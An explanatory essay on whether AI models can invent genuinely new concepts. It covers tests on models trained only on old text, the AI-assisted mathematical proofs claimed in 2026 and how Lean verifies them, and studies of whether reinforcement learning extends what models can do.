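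More old text would help, up to a point. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT of 2022. A cutoff of 1911 or 1900 would leave less text. Only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's text comes from its collection of Royal Society papers, though its books also include science. All these collections are mainly in English, while much of what Einstein read and wrote was in German. A fair test would also need the German, French and Italian literature.

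Einstein read far less text than even GPT-1900 was trained on. If a model failed because it had too little text, that would therefore show that current training methods need much more text than a person does. It wouldn't show that models trained this way can't produce new concepts once they have enough.

Other researchers try to use modern models anyway. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) includes prompts telling a model to assume it never learned anything after a certain year. Such prompts may be useful for imitating a historical writer, but a model that acts as if it doesn't know about relativity can still use what it knows to decide which idea to "discover".

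*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, removes technical terms from the problem instead of removing knowledge from the model. It restates landmark discoveries as puzzles and asks models to reconstruct the solutions. This prevents simple recall by keyword, but a model may still recognise a disguised problem, much as a physicist would recognise a story about a man in a falling lift. The 2025 version used problems from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, and 20 experts helped evaluate the solutions. These were conceptual, and nobody tested them by experiment. Hiding the vocabulary tests whether a model can find an idea again without the usual cues, which is closer to reframing than to inventing a concept.

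Wolf has suggested testing models on a finding too new for them to have read about, which would avoid some of these difficulties. The model could then be any size, although its training text may include preprints, talks and other hints of the result.

### What a pass or a failure would show

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that present training methods, with enough text, could lead a model to discover relativity. She tests a small model and it fails. A model that small would fail 99% of the time even if the methods work in principle, and it would always fail if they don't. Her estimate should therefore fall only from 50% to 49.7%. These numbers are invented, but the case of GPT-1900 is roughly similar.

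A pass by a larger model could be very informative if leaks are rare. Suppose a capable method would produce a genuine pass 20% of the time, and leaks or generous graders would produce a false one 10% of the time whether or not the method is capable. A pass would raise her estimate that the method is capable from 50% to 74%. If false passes fell to 1%, it would raise her estimate to 95%, so careful filtering may help more than a somewhat bigger model.

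If a model genuinely discovered relativity, that would refute the claim that language models are structurally incapable of such a discovery, but a single success wouldn't show how often they can make one. A failure would be evidence against the model's ability to invent concepts only if it were otherwise a competent physicist of its time. Testers could check this with university examination papers from the period. They could also train a second model on the same text plus a few books about relativity. If the second model couldn't use the theory to calculate Mercury's orbit, the first model's failure would be little evidence about its ability to invent.

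Developers might get a cut-off model to that level with reinforcement learning on mathematics, where a program can check the answers without using any later physics. The test itself should include several discoveries of different sizes, along with cases where the old theory was right, such as the orbit of Uranus, where a model that proposed a new law of gravity would lose points. The model should get the decisive experiment as part of a large collection of results, many of them irrelevant or mistaken. It should also be able to publish a wrong theory and try again. Testers would count every run, score predictions against measurements they had held back, and give hints one at a time to find the step where the model was stuck.

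Benrimoh and colleagues also propose giving a system all current knowledge and asking it to make a new breakthrough. Nobody knows the answer yet, so it can't leak to the system, but physicists also have to judge the result without knowing the answer. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page approach to quantum gravity that he had developed with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that another physicist, Jonathan Oppenheim, pointed to problems caused by the AI, and that the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called the work a "publicity stunt". The approach's finite results and its agreement with Einstein's equations at low energies would be good signs if they hold up. But like several older approaches to quantum gravity, it lacks experimental support,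 and physicists have no measurement yet that favours one of them over the rest.

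## Did the mathematical proofs of 2026 need new concepts?

Mathematics has produced the clearest cases of AI solving problems that people had failed to solve, because a computer can sometimes check a proof in a day, even if no person understands it yet. Physicists, by contrast, may wait decades to find out whether an approach to quantum gravity is right. Even a correct proof of a famous theorem might not contain a new concept, though. It may be a very long argument built from ideas that mathematicians already had.

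In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this the first time a language model resolved a somewhat famous problem. Six months later, AI companies and their employees had claimed solutions to two of the seven Millennium Prize problems and to part of a third. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one.

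On 8 September, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased model and directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, found it in 88 hours. On 6 October, the company released 722 manuscripts, some of which it has since retracted. That day it also announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

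OpenAI made three more claims on 26 October. The first is that its model proved the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. Under this conjecture, a shape that contains a needle of length one pointing in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even though its volume can be zero. Mathematicians had proved this only in up to three dimensions. The second claim is that the model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that a standard kind of logic puzzle with *n* yes-or-no variables takes at least *c*ⁿ steps to solve in the worst case, for some fixed *c* greater than 1. If so, faster algorithms exist than most computer scientists thought possible. The third claim is that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical definition.

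On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check.

| Result | Announced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations can break down | 8 September | Lean accepts a proof, but it differs from the one in the paper |
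| 722 manuscripts, and quasi-Riemann | 6 October | Experts have worked through quasi-Riemann; OpenAI has retracted some manuscripts |
| Kakeya conjecture true, Exponential Time Hypothesis false | 26 October | OpenAI has released the model's output for experts to study |
| Yang–Mills theory exists | 26 October | Lean accepts a proof; physicists dispute how much it establishes |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Several independent checkers accept the proof |

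Reports differ on whether Alpöge also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes a note in which Alpöge claims that he did and says he expects to extend the method further. The Lean community's official statement certifies only the original hypothesis. But unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also checked a generalised version, for Dirichlet L-functions. These describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on, much as Riemann's zeta function describes the primes as a whole. Mathematicians also use "generalised" for wider families of functions, which the proof doesn't cover.

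Many reports gave the proof's length as 250,000 pages, after Alpöge mentioned a machine-written draft of that size. He has since apologised for a joke about the figure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Lean code has about 17 million lines.

### What Lean checks

A Lean file contains a formal statement and its proof. A small program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from definitions, earlier results or Lean's three standard axioms. Most authors build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

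The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement is the problem people care about. If someone names a theorem "Riemann hypothesis" but has it state that 1 + 1 = 2, Lean will accept the proof. In a real case, Logan presented code as a proof of the hypothesis, and the number theorist David Loeffler pointed out in an online exchange that the code only stated a claim without proving it, and that the claim was not the Riemann hypothesis (Logan and Loeffler, 2025).

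Alpöge's proof doesn't have this problem, because the formal statement already existed. Loeffler and Stoll describe how they added it to Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several checkers then accepted the proof, and that two of them have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. The theorem is therefore very unlikely to be wrong. In early December the Clay Institute still hadn't decided about the prize, which requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians.

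A correct Lean proof can also be published with a paper that explains a different argument. In October, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch is only a small reason to doubt the theorem, but it is a bigger problem for judging whether the proof contains a new idea, because the readable argument is not the one that Lean checked.

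The Yang–Mills prize problem asks mathematicians to show that the theory exists and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claims to have shown only that the theory exists. It asked five physicists to assess the proof, and on 10 November they accepted it after checking that the roughly one million lines of Lean code matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147 pages of explanation.

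Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) that the official description of the problem excludes this kind of existence proof, which shows that a series of approximations must have a limit without establishing enough about that limit. A simpler example is the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, .... Because it stays between −1 and 1, a general theorem guarantees that some selection of its terms settles to a limit, but the theorem doesn't establish whether that limit is 1 or −1. If Woit is right, the Lean proof can be correct and still not solve half of the prize problem.

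### Making a fluid blow up

The Navier–Stokes equations for a fluid of constant density are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0,

where *u* is the velocity, *p* the pressure, *ν* the friction within the fluid and *f* an outside force such as stirring. The second term on the left describes how the fluid carries its own motion along, which can concentrate the motion into a smaller and smaller space. Friction spreads it out again. The prize problem asks if a smooth flow can ever reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a *blow-up*.

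An equation for a single number *y* shows how a force can make the difference:

rate of change of *y* = *y*² − 2*y* + *f*.

Here *y*² represents the concentrating motion and −2*y* represents friction. If *y* starts at 1 and there is no force, its initial rate of change is −1, and it shrinks towards zero. With a force of 3, the right-hand side equals (*y* − 1)² + 2, which is always at least 2. So *y* keeps growing and reaches infinity after about 1.1 units of time, even though the force stays at 3.

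In the real problem, the force must also be smooth. Without this condition, anyone could pick a flow that becomes infinite, put it into the equations, and define *f* as whatever makes the two sides equal. Normally that force would become infinite too. The hard part is finding a flow that becomes infinite while the force stays smooth.

Most experts left *f* out of the equations because they assumed it didn't affect whether a blow-up was possible. *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* (Howlett, 2026) explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa realised it might. Around the autumn of 2025, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge took up the pair's approach, using Anthropic's models. On 15 August 2026 they proved a blow-up for the Euler equations, which are the same equations without friction.

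OpenAI's agents then dealt with the case that includes friction. Buckmaster alleges that rumours of his method had reached OpenAI and that its researchers completed the proof with a single prompt. OpenAI denies the allegations. A single prompt may have given almost no help or may have named the method to use, so its wording would be better evidence of what the agents discovered themselves than the number of agents. Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result of their own in November.

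Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa reframed the problem by giving up the assumption that the force, which had always been in the official statement, didn't matter. The agents contributed a very difficult proof within that approach. The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026) quotes Benjamin Antieau of Northwestern University, who felt awe at the result but said the AI was following mathematicians who had been developing this approach for many years. Putting friction back may have required some new technique, since friction works against a blow-up. The mismatch that Hansen's team found makes it harder to tell whether it did, because there may be two techniques to look for.

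Another AI result on fluids took a different approach. Anima Anandkumar of Caltech told the same paper that her team had solved the Euler equations with a neural network that did not rely on earlier researchers' work. Unlike a language model, this kind of network combines data with the laws of physics. She said OpenAI was in some sense "more reliant on humans than we are", though her team still had to design and test its model.

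### From Stepanov's curves to the primes

Riemann's hypothesis says that every zero of his zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, has a real part of ½. This is equivalent to a statement about how evenly the primes are spread. Go through the numbers up to *X*, and every time you meet a power of a prime *p*, add log *p*. For *X* = 10 the relevant numbers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the total is

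3 log 2 + 2 log 3 + log 5 + log 7 ≈ 7.8.

For *X* = 100 the total is about 94.0. It always stays fairly close to *X*, and under the hypothesis the difference grows hardly faster than √*X*. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis allows a larger difference, up to about *X* raised to some fixed power below 1. If *X* is a million million, √*X* is one million, while *X* to the power 0.9 is about 63 billion.

Experts who have worked through OpenAI's proof of the weaker statement found many familiar ideas in it, though one quoted in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) finds its implications "staggering". Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the proof uses things people had "toyed with" but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. In Boden's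 scheme, this would be combinational creativity of a very high order.

Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 for a simpler problem. Stepanov counted the solutions of certain equations in number systems with *q* elements, such as the remainders after division by a prime. He constructed a polynomial with a *multiple* root at every solution, which means that both the polynomial and its derivative are zero there. For example, (*x* − 3)² has a double root at 3, where its derivative, 2(*x* − 3), is also zero.

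A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* roots, counting a double root twice and so on. If each of *N* solutions is a root *m* times over, then *mN* can't exceed *D*, so

*N* ≤ *D*/*m*.

Raising *m* improves this bound, but the polynomial then needs a higher degree. In simple versions of the argument, the uncertainty in the count is proportional to *m* + *q*/*m*. For *q* = 10,000, this sum is 1,010 when *m* is 10, falls to 200 when *m* is 100, and rises back to 1,010 when *m* is 1,000. The best choice is *m* = √*q*, which leaves an uncertainty proportional to √*q*, the same square root that appears in Riemann's hypothesis.

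The method doesn't carry over directly to primes, because it uses derivatives to create multiple roots and whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge instead uses a chain of *theta lifts*, an established technique for turning one highly symmetric function into another of a different type. In his account, each lift imitates one unit of multiplicity. Claude suggested using a chain of √*X* lifts to count primes up to *X*, or a thousand lifts for primes up to a million.

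Alpöge expects this choice of length to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but he also asks what else the length could have been. Stepanov's argument does point to a square root. Using such a long chain at all is probably more surprising, and Alpöge seems to have contributed much of that idea. He had been trying to combine two ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. He says Claude then astonished him with tens of contributions and "far outpaced" him near the end.

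This account of the proof is provisional. In a footnote, Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his description, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has posted a draft that explains some of the methods.

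### How to recognise a new concept

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect the solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. A proof that connected existing concepts could meet that expectation without introducing a new one. Almost any long proof also contains new definitions, but most are just convenient abbreviations. A definition or technique should count as a new mathematical concept only if other mathematicians adopt it, it shortens other proofs, and it leads to questions that people couldn't easily have asked before.

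The concept of a *group* meets all three criteria. A group is a collection of operations that you can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations that fit a cube back into its own outline. In any group of *n* operations, repeating one of them *n* times has the same effect as doing nothing, so repeating any of the cube's rotations 24 times returns the cube to where it started. The numbers 1 to 6 also form a group if you multiply them and keep only the remainder after division by 7, so the sixth power of each leaves a remainder of 1. For example, 2⁶ is 64, which is 9 × 7 + 1. One short proof covers both facts and countless others. The concept also allowed mathematicians to ask which basic building blocks, called simple groups, make up all the finite groups, a question that took them most of the twentieth century to answer.

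Évariste Galois was using groups by about 1830, but his main work on them wasn't published until 1846, and the concept took decades more to become standard. So it would be unfair to fault a proof from November 2026 because nobody has adopted its ideas by December.

The Navier–Stokes proof uses the force to produce the blow-up, an idea that came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and that Buckmaster, Alpöge and OpenAI's agents all adopted. The Yang–Mills proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s, which suggests that the main obstacle was the amount of work rather than a missing concept. Woit thinks much less of the result than Witten does, but when the full manuscript came out he too saw "little in the way of the new ideas"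 that the field needs (*The Shepherds Release the Flock*).

The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis should be easier to judge, because if it is correct and yields algorithms that people can write down, computer scientists will soon find out whether the same method speeds up other problems.

The Riemann proof is the most likely to contain a new concept. At first glance, Keating found it "completely different" from what he had seen in the quasi-Riemann proof. The same method covers both the original hypothesis and the version for Dirichlet L-functions, and Alpöge expects it to cover more. In IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile says that a proof people understood could complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone". If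 theta lifts can also replace multiplicity in other problems, Alpöge and Claude will have added an important entry to that dictionary.

Many theorems have been proved on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the proof establishes all of them at once. This isn't evidence of a new concept, because any correct proof would have had the same effect, even an uninformative check of a trillion cases. A new concept has to be useful even to someone who already knows that the theorem is true.

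One of the two ideas Alpöge was combining may already be a smaller example. He writes that it was "already new and shocking" and made a celebrated older result very simple to prove. His timeline of the project begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced something he calls the Stepanov determinant. If that is the idea he means, and OpenAI's model invented it, then a machine-made technique had shortened an existing proof and was in use at a rival company within six weeks. Specialists could settle whether the determinant is new by comparing it with the earlier literature.

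### Understanding what the machine did

Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University said in September that AI was not yet making "leaps of creativity that really involve creating new mathematics". He speculated that AI companies might make such leaps their next target. His assessment fits what experts have reported about Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills, but the Riemann proof came two months later and may have made it out of date.

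Other mathematicians' descriptions of the Riemann proof mostly allow for both human and machine ideas. Sutherland says that it builds on the work of many people (Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*). Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compares Alpöge to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" (in a report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*). When someone had earlier asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, it failed but proved something new about the zeta function. Anthropic similarly credits Claude with extending mathematicians' ideas in surprising ways in that earlier result.

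Tao's worry is about understanding. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, he wrote that the solution had deprived people of the lessons, insights, collaborations and new targets they would have gained by working on the problem. The mathematician David Bessis also puts understanding first. He sees the concepts that people develop as the real substance of mathematics, and thinks theorems matter largely because of them. On this view, 17 million lines that nobody understands add little to mathematics until somebody extracts the ideas.

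Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. But people's current understanding of the proof doesn't reliably show whether it contains new concepts. Its Lean code may include a powerful concept that no reader has noticed, and even a very clear proof may use only old concepts.

The code may help people find such a concept. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the argument greatly. They can look for constructions that recur throughout it, much as DreamCoder searches for fragments that its solutions share, and then measure how much longer the proof becomes without each one. A construction that shortens this proof by a million lines and also shortens proofs elsewhere in Mathlib would be a strong candidate for a new concept. If Claude used it thousands of times without naming it, mathematicians would have to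 decide whether Claude or the person who named it had invented the concept.

They may also have a human proof to compare it with. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof of more than 900 pages after almost 12 years of work without AI. Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, considers it credible and says it takes a completely different approach. If it holds up, specialists can compare how useful the two proofs are for solving other problems.

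### How often do the models fail?

A list of solved problems doesn't show how many the models attempted. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts could have come from a thousand problems or a hundred thousand. Epoch AI, the research group behind the FrontierMath benchmark, measured a success rate by giving AI a fixed budget to work on 68 open Erdős problems. The AI solved two, or about 3%.

The record on the Millennium Prize problems looks much better, with two of the six open problems apparently solved in under three months. Mathematicians had named these problems long in advance, so the companies couldn't have picked them afterwards for suiting AI. But the companies could put far more computing power into each problem than a fixed-budget test allows, and experts had already found promising approaches to at least some of them. The remaining Erdős problems may also be harder than they look, since people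 and models have already solved many of the easier ones.

Some of the 66 problems the AI didn't solve may have needed only more computing time, so its 3% success rate doesn't show that it failed for lack of new concepts. Epoch could learn more by giving the AI more computing time on half of the unsolved problems and an expert's suggested approach on the other half. If the suggestions helped much more than the extra time, the AI's main difficulty would be finding the approach. Epoch could also record whether each successful proof introduces a definition or technique that later helps with another problem on the list.

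## Does the way models are trained keep them inside what is already known?

If models have trouble finding new approaches, the cause may be the way they learn. Zahavy made a detailed case for this in January 2026, months before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs. He argues by elimination, with general relativity as his example and three kinds of inference from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce:

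- *Deduction* applies a rule to a case. Given Newton's law and a list of planets, an astronomer can calculate where Uranus will be.
- *Induction* goes from many cases to a rule, as when someone finds Kepler's third law in a table of distances and periods.
- *Abduction* explains a surprising fact. Given Newton's law and the odd path of Uranus, Le Verrier inferred that there was an unseen planet.

Zahavy argues that neither induction nor deduction could have produced general relativity. Induction would have failed because Newton's law made almost no errors for a learner to correct, and deduction only works out the consequences of existing premises. He concludes that Einstein used abduction, and thinks he did so by imagining physical experiences, which a language model has never had.

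The errors in Newton's theory were small. Mercury travels about 540 million arcseconds around the Sun in a century, and the unexplained shift in its orbit was 43. A network trained to reduce its average error on planetary positions would improve almost not at all by accounting for that shift. But astronomers considered it large because it was large compared with the precision of their measurements. A language model also learns from what physicists wrote, including their worries about conflicts between theories. Zahavy allows that a model could search the literature and notice that the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism conflicts with Newton's absolute time, much as a program finds a bug in code. So a model could have a reason to look for a new theory even if the old one predicted nearly everything correctly.

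The claim about deduction is true, but a computer can propose premises in some other way and use deduction to check them. Zahavy grants that a model that started with Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the field equations, and that a system could find the mistake about static fields by trying different subsets of the assumptions. But he doubts that logic can pick the right new premise. For example, logic alone could not choose between Lorentz's ether theory and Einstein's special relativity.

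The last step depends on what counts as abduction. Zahavy's definition covers inferring an unseen object under a known rule, as with Neptune, and inferring a new rule. Only inferring a new rule would lead to general relativity. He accepts that Chollet's original ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a hidden rule from two to five examples, require an abductive leap. The best models now also work out the hidden rules of nearly all the games in ARC-AGI-3, so by his standard they can make some abductive leaps. But he thinks the puzzles lack the physical part of Einstein's reasoning, which was imagining how it would feel to stand in an accelerating lift.

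A single historical case is weak evidence for calling models "structurally incapable". Werner Heisenberg took almost the opposite route to quantum mechanics in 1925, when he stopped trying to picture electron orbits and worked with arrays of numbers tied to the light that atoms emit. Not all of Zahavy's other examples involve simulation. One is Kepler's partly mystical belief that the Sun belonged at the centre, which a model could learn from books. Zahavy also says his proposal is tailored to the physical sciences and that mathematics would need a different kind of simulation. His argument gives a reason to expect difficulty, but he doesn't test it on a model.

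### What text prediction rewards

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model on the books of 1911, in which the words "gravity is a" continue with "force" 999 times in 1,000 and with "curvature" once. The model minimises its average error by giving "force" a probability of 99.9% and "curvature" 0.1%, so it can still produce the rare idea. But an idea that needs five unusual choices in a row, each with a probability of 1%, turns up on average once in ten billion attempts. This training also doesn't teach the model whether a rare continuation is a good idea or a misprint.

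Users can make rare words more likely by raising the *temperature*, *T*, which replaces each probability *p* with a number proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). At a temperature of 2, the probability of "curvature" rises from 0.1% to about 3%, and so does the probability of every equally rare misprint.

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, studied a different weakness, in producing ideas that require planning ahead. One of their examples is the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of "sneakers" first, although it comes last. The researchers built an abstract version from a hidden network of parents and children. Each training example names two children and then their shared parent, and the model has to produce new examples. By the time the model has to name the parent in training, it can infer the answer from the two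 children, so it gets little practice at choosing a parent in advance.

They scored each model by the share of its outputs that were valid, absent from the training data and not repeats. If 20 of 100 outputs are invalid, 40 are copies and 10 are repeats, the score is 30%. They then compared ordinary training with *teacherless* training, in which the model predicts a whole sequence without seeing the correct earlier words. On all four tasks, a model with two billion parameters scored higher and copied less after teacherless training. Diffusion models, which start with noise and refine the whole sequence together, also did comparatively well.

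Nagarajan and colleagues describe next-word training as inefficient on these tasks rather than incapable, since models trained this way do learn them, but less well from the same data. Their models also had to plan without writing anything down, whereas a current reasoning model can work out a punchline in its written reasoning before it starts the joke. The new examples all follow the old pattern, so the experiments cover Boden's combinational and exploratory creativity but not the transformational kind.

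They also tried a different source of randomness, called *seed-conditioning*. Each training example begins with a random string. After training, starting a request with a new random string leads to a new output, even if the model always picks its most likely next word. This worked about as well as raising the temperature, and sometimes better. They suggest that temperature makes the model weigh many possible ideas at every word, while a seed may let it settle on one idea at the start.

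Later work applies similar methods to prompts. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the model a random string and tells it to use the contents to guide its choices. *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts* (2026) found that adding unrelated concepts to a prompt makes the answers more varied, but leaves open whether this can produce truly novel ideas. A more varied set of answers is more likely to include a good idea, but someone still has to find it.

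### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning can do some of this selecting, if a program can check the answers. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts a problem several times, and each attempt earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training signal for an attempt is

(its reward − the average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then gets a signal of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so training makes the successful attempts more likely. If all eight fail, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore seems able to strengthen only what the model already does occasionally.

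Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises that 2% to 60%, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already solve the problem. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on mathematics problems it had not trained on.

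| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's score on a single attempt but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve at all. The pattern was similar for other models and for programming and visual problems. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored about nine points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved 23, and the trained one solved 19 of those 23 and no others. But on one sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the untrained model missed, and some trained models stayed slightly ahead even at 256 attempts.

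Lucky guesses could explain some of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working for the hardest AIME problems, after removing those that were easy to guess. For five of the six they could judge, the untrained model had produced at least one valid solution. Results were similar on programming problems, where a program must pass a set of tests and is much less likely to be right by luck.

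They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce. By contrast, training a small model on the written reasoning of a stronger one widened the range of problems it could solve, but this doesn't explain how the stronger model learned its methods. They leave open whether much longer reinforcement learning would change the result.

### Getting past a score of zero

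*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with OMEGA, mentions ProRL, an experiment in which longer training improved a model on letter puzzles it had been bad at. Sun, Cao and colleagues ran their own test in an invented programming language based on Manufactoria, a game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A model with four billion parameters solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

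Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because every attempt scored zero. Training therefore began with partial credit for each test a program passed, then went back to rewarding only perfect programs. For about 450 steps, under 1% of the programs were perfect. Then the rate rose sharply, and the model eventually solved the whole family of problems. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a method that was out of the model's practical reach. The same recipe failed on a harder family, where the model never produced a perfect program.

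They also trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls and tested it on problems from each of Boden's three categories. It solved 60–70% of the problems that combined separately practised skills, such as a moving box with gravity, compared with almost none before training. It still solved almost none of the transformative problems. In one example, a ball's starting position makes it bounce in a perfectly repeating path, which calls for a different kind of solution.

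Partial credit could also mislead a scientist. A scorer who looked only at Mercury's orbit would have preferred the hypothetical planet Vulcan to Einstein's *Entwurf* theory, and so would have discouraged him from pursuing the idea of curved space.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered five models' scores by an average of 0.5 points when the models had 256 attempts at each problem. They then tried a different procedure. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve, showed it a teacher's worked solutions, and continued with reinforcement learning. The scores rose to 9.8 points above those of the original models, but the teacher had supplied the new methods.

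In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch, without a teacher, on a toy language, so they knew everything it had seen. The language has rules for replacing strings of letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a single letter, and on the harder problems it didn't have room in its answer to write out every step. Before reinforcement learning, it solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts because it had learned shortcuts such as replacing "bae" directly with "a", which combines the two rules above. It then used the same shortcuts in other problems.

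Only imitating successful attempts worked less well. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and a faulty step appears in two of the successes and three of the failures. A model that imitates the successes will copy the faulty step. Reinforcement learning makes the faulty step less likely because that step is more common among the failures. The shortcuts also never developed reliably in models whose earlier training had included the individual replacements but few chains of them.

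Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on logic circuits. The model also learned one type of simplification that its training had never required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine circuits. Like named functions in a program library, these shortcuts let the model reach solutions that were previously too long. This is a modest form of concept invention, although every shortcut is made of rules the model already knew.

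The results conflict less than the papers' titles do. Yue and colleagues used a few hundred steps of ordinary training on mixed problems, where a model gets most of its reward from problems it can already sometimes solve. The later studies used problems the model could not solve, with training set up to give it some useful signal anyway. All the studies used small models, so they show how the training works rather than what the best systems of late 2026 can do.

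They also all had a final answer to check. Scoring a model on its final answer can teach reframing, because a better representation raises the score as soon as it solves the problem. It can also teach a model to give up a false rule in a simulated world, where the rule soon leads to wrong predictions. Teaching concept invention is harder, since much of a concept's value comes from problems that people haven't posed yet. Developers could reward a concept for helping with a second set of problems withheld until later, but they would have to guess which problems will matter.

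### Search with an automatic checker

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) improve on a language model's output without retraining the model. The model writes variations on a program, a checker runs and scores them, and the best ones go into the next prompt. Suppose a good idea needs three unusual changes, and the model makes each one once in 1,000 tries. It would make all three together once in a billion tries. But if each change improves the score, the search can keep them one at a time and needs only about 3,000 tries.

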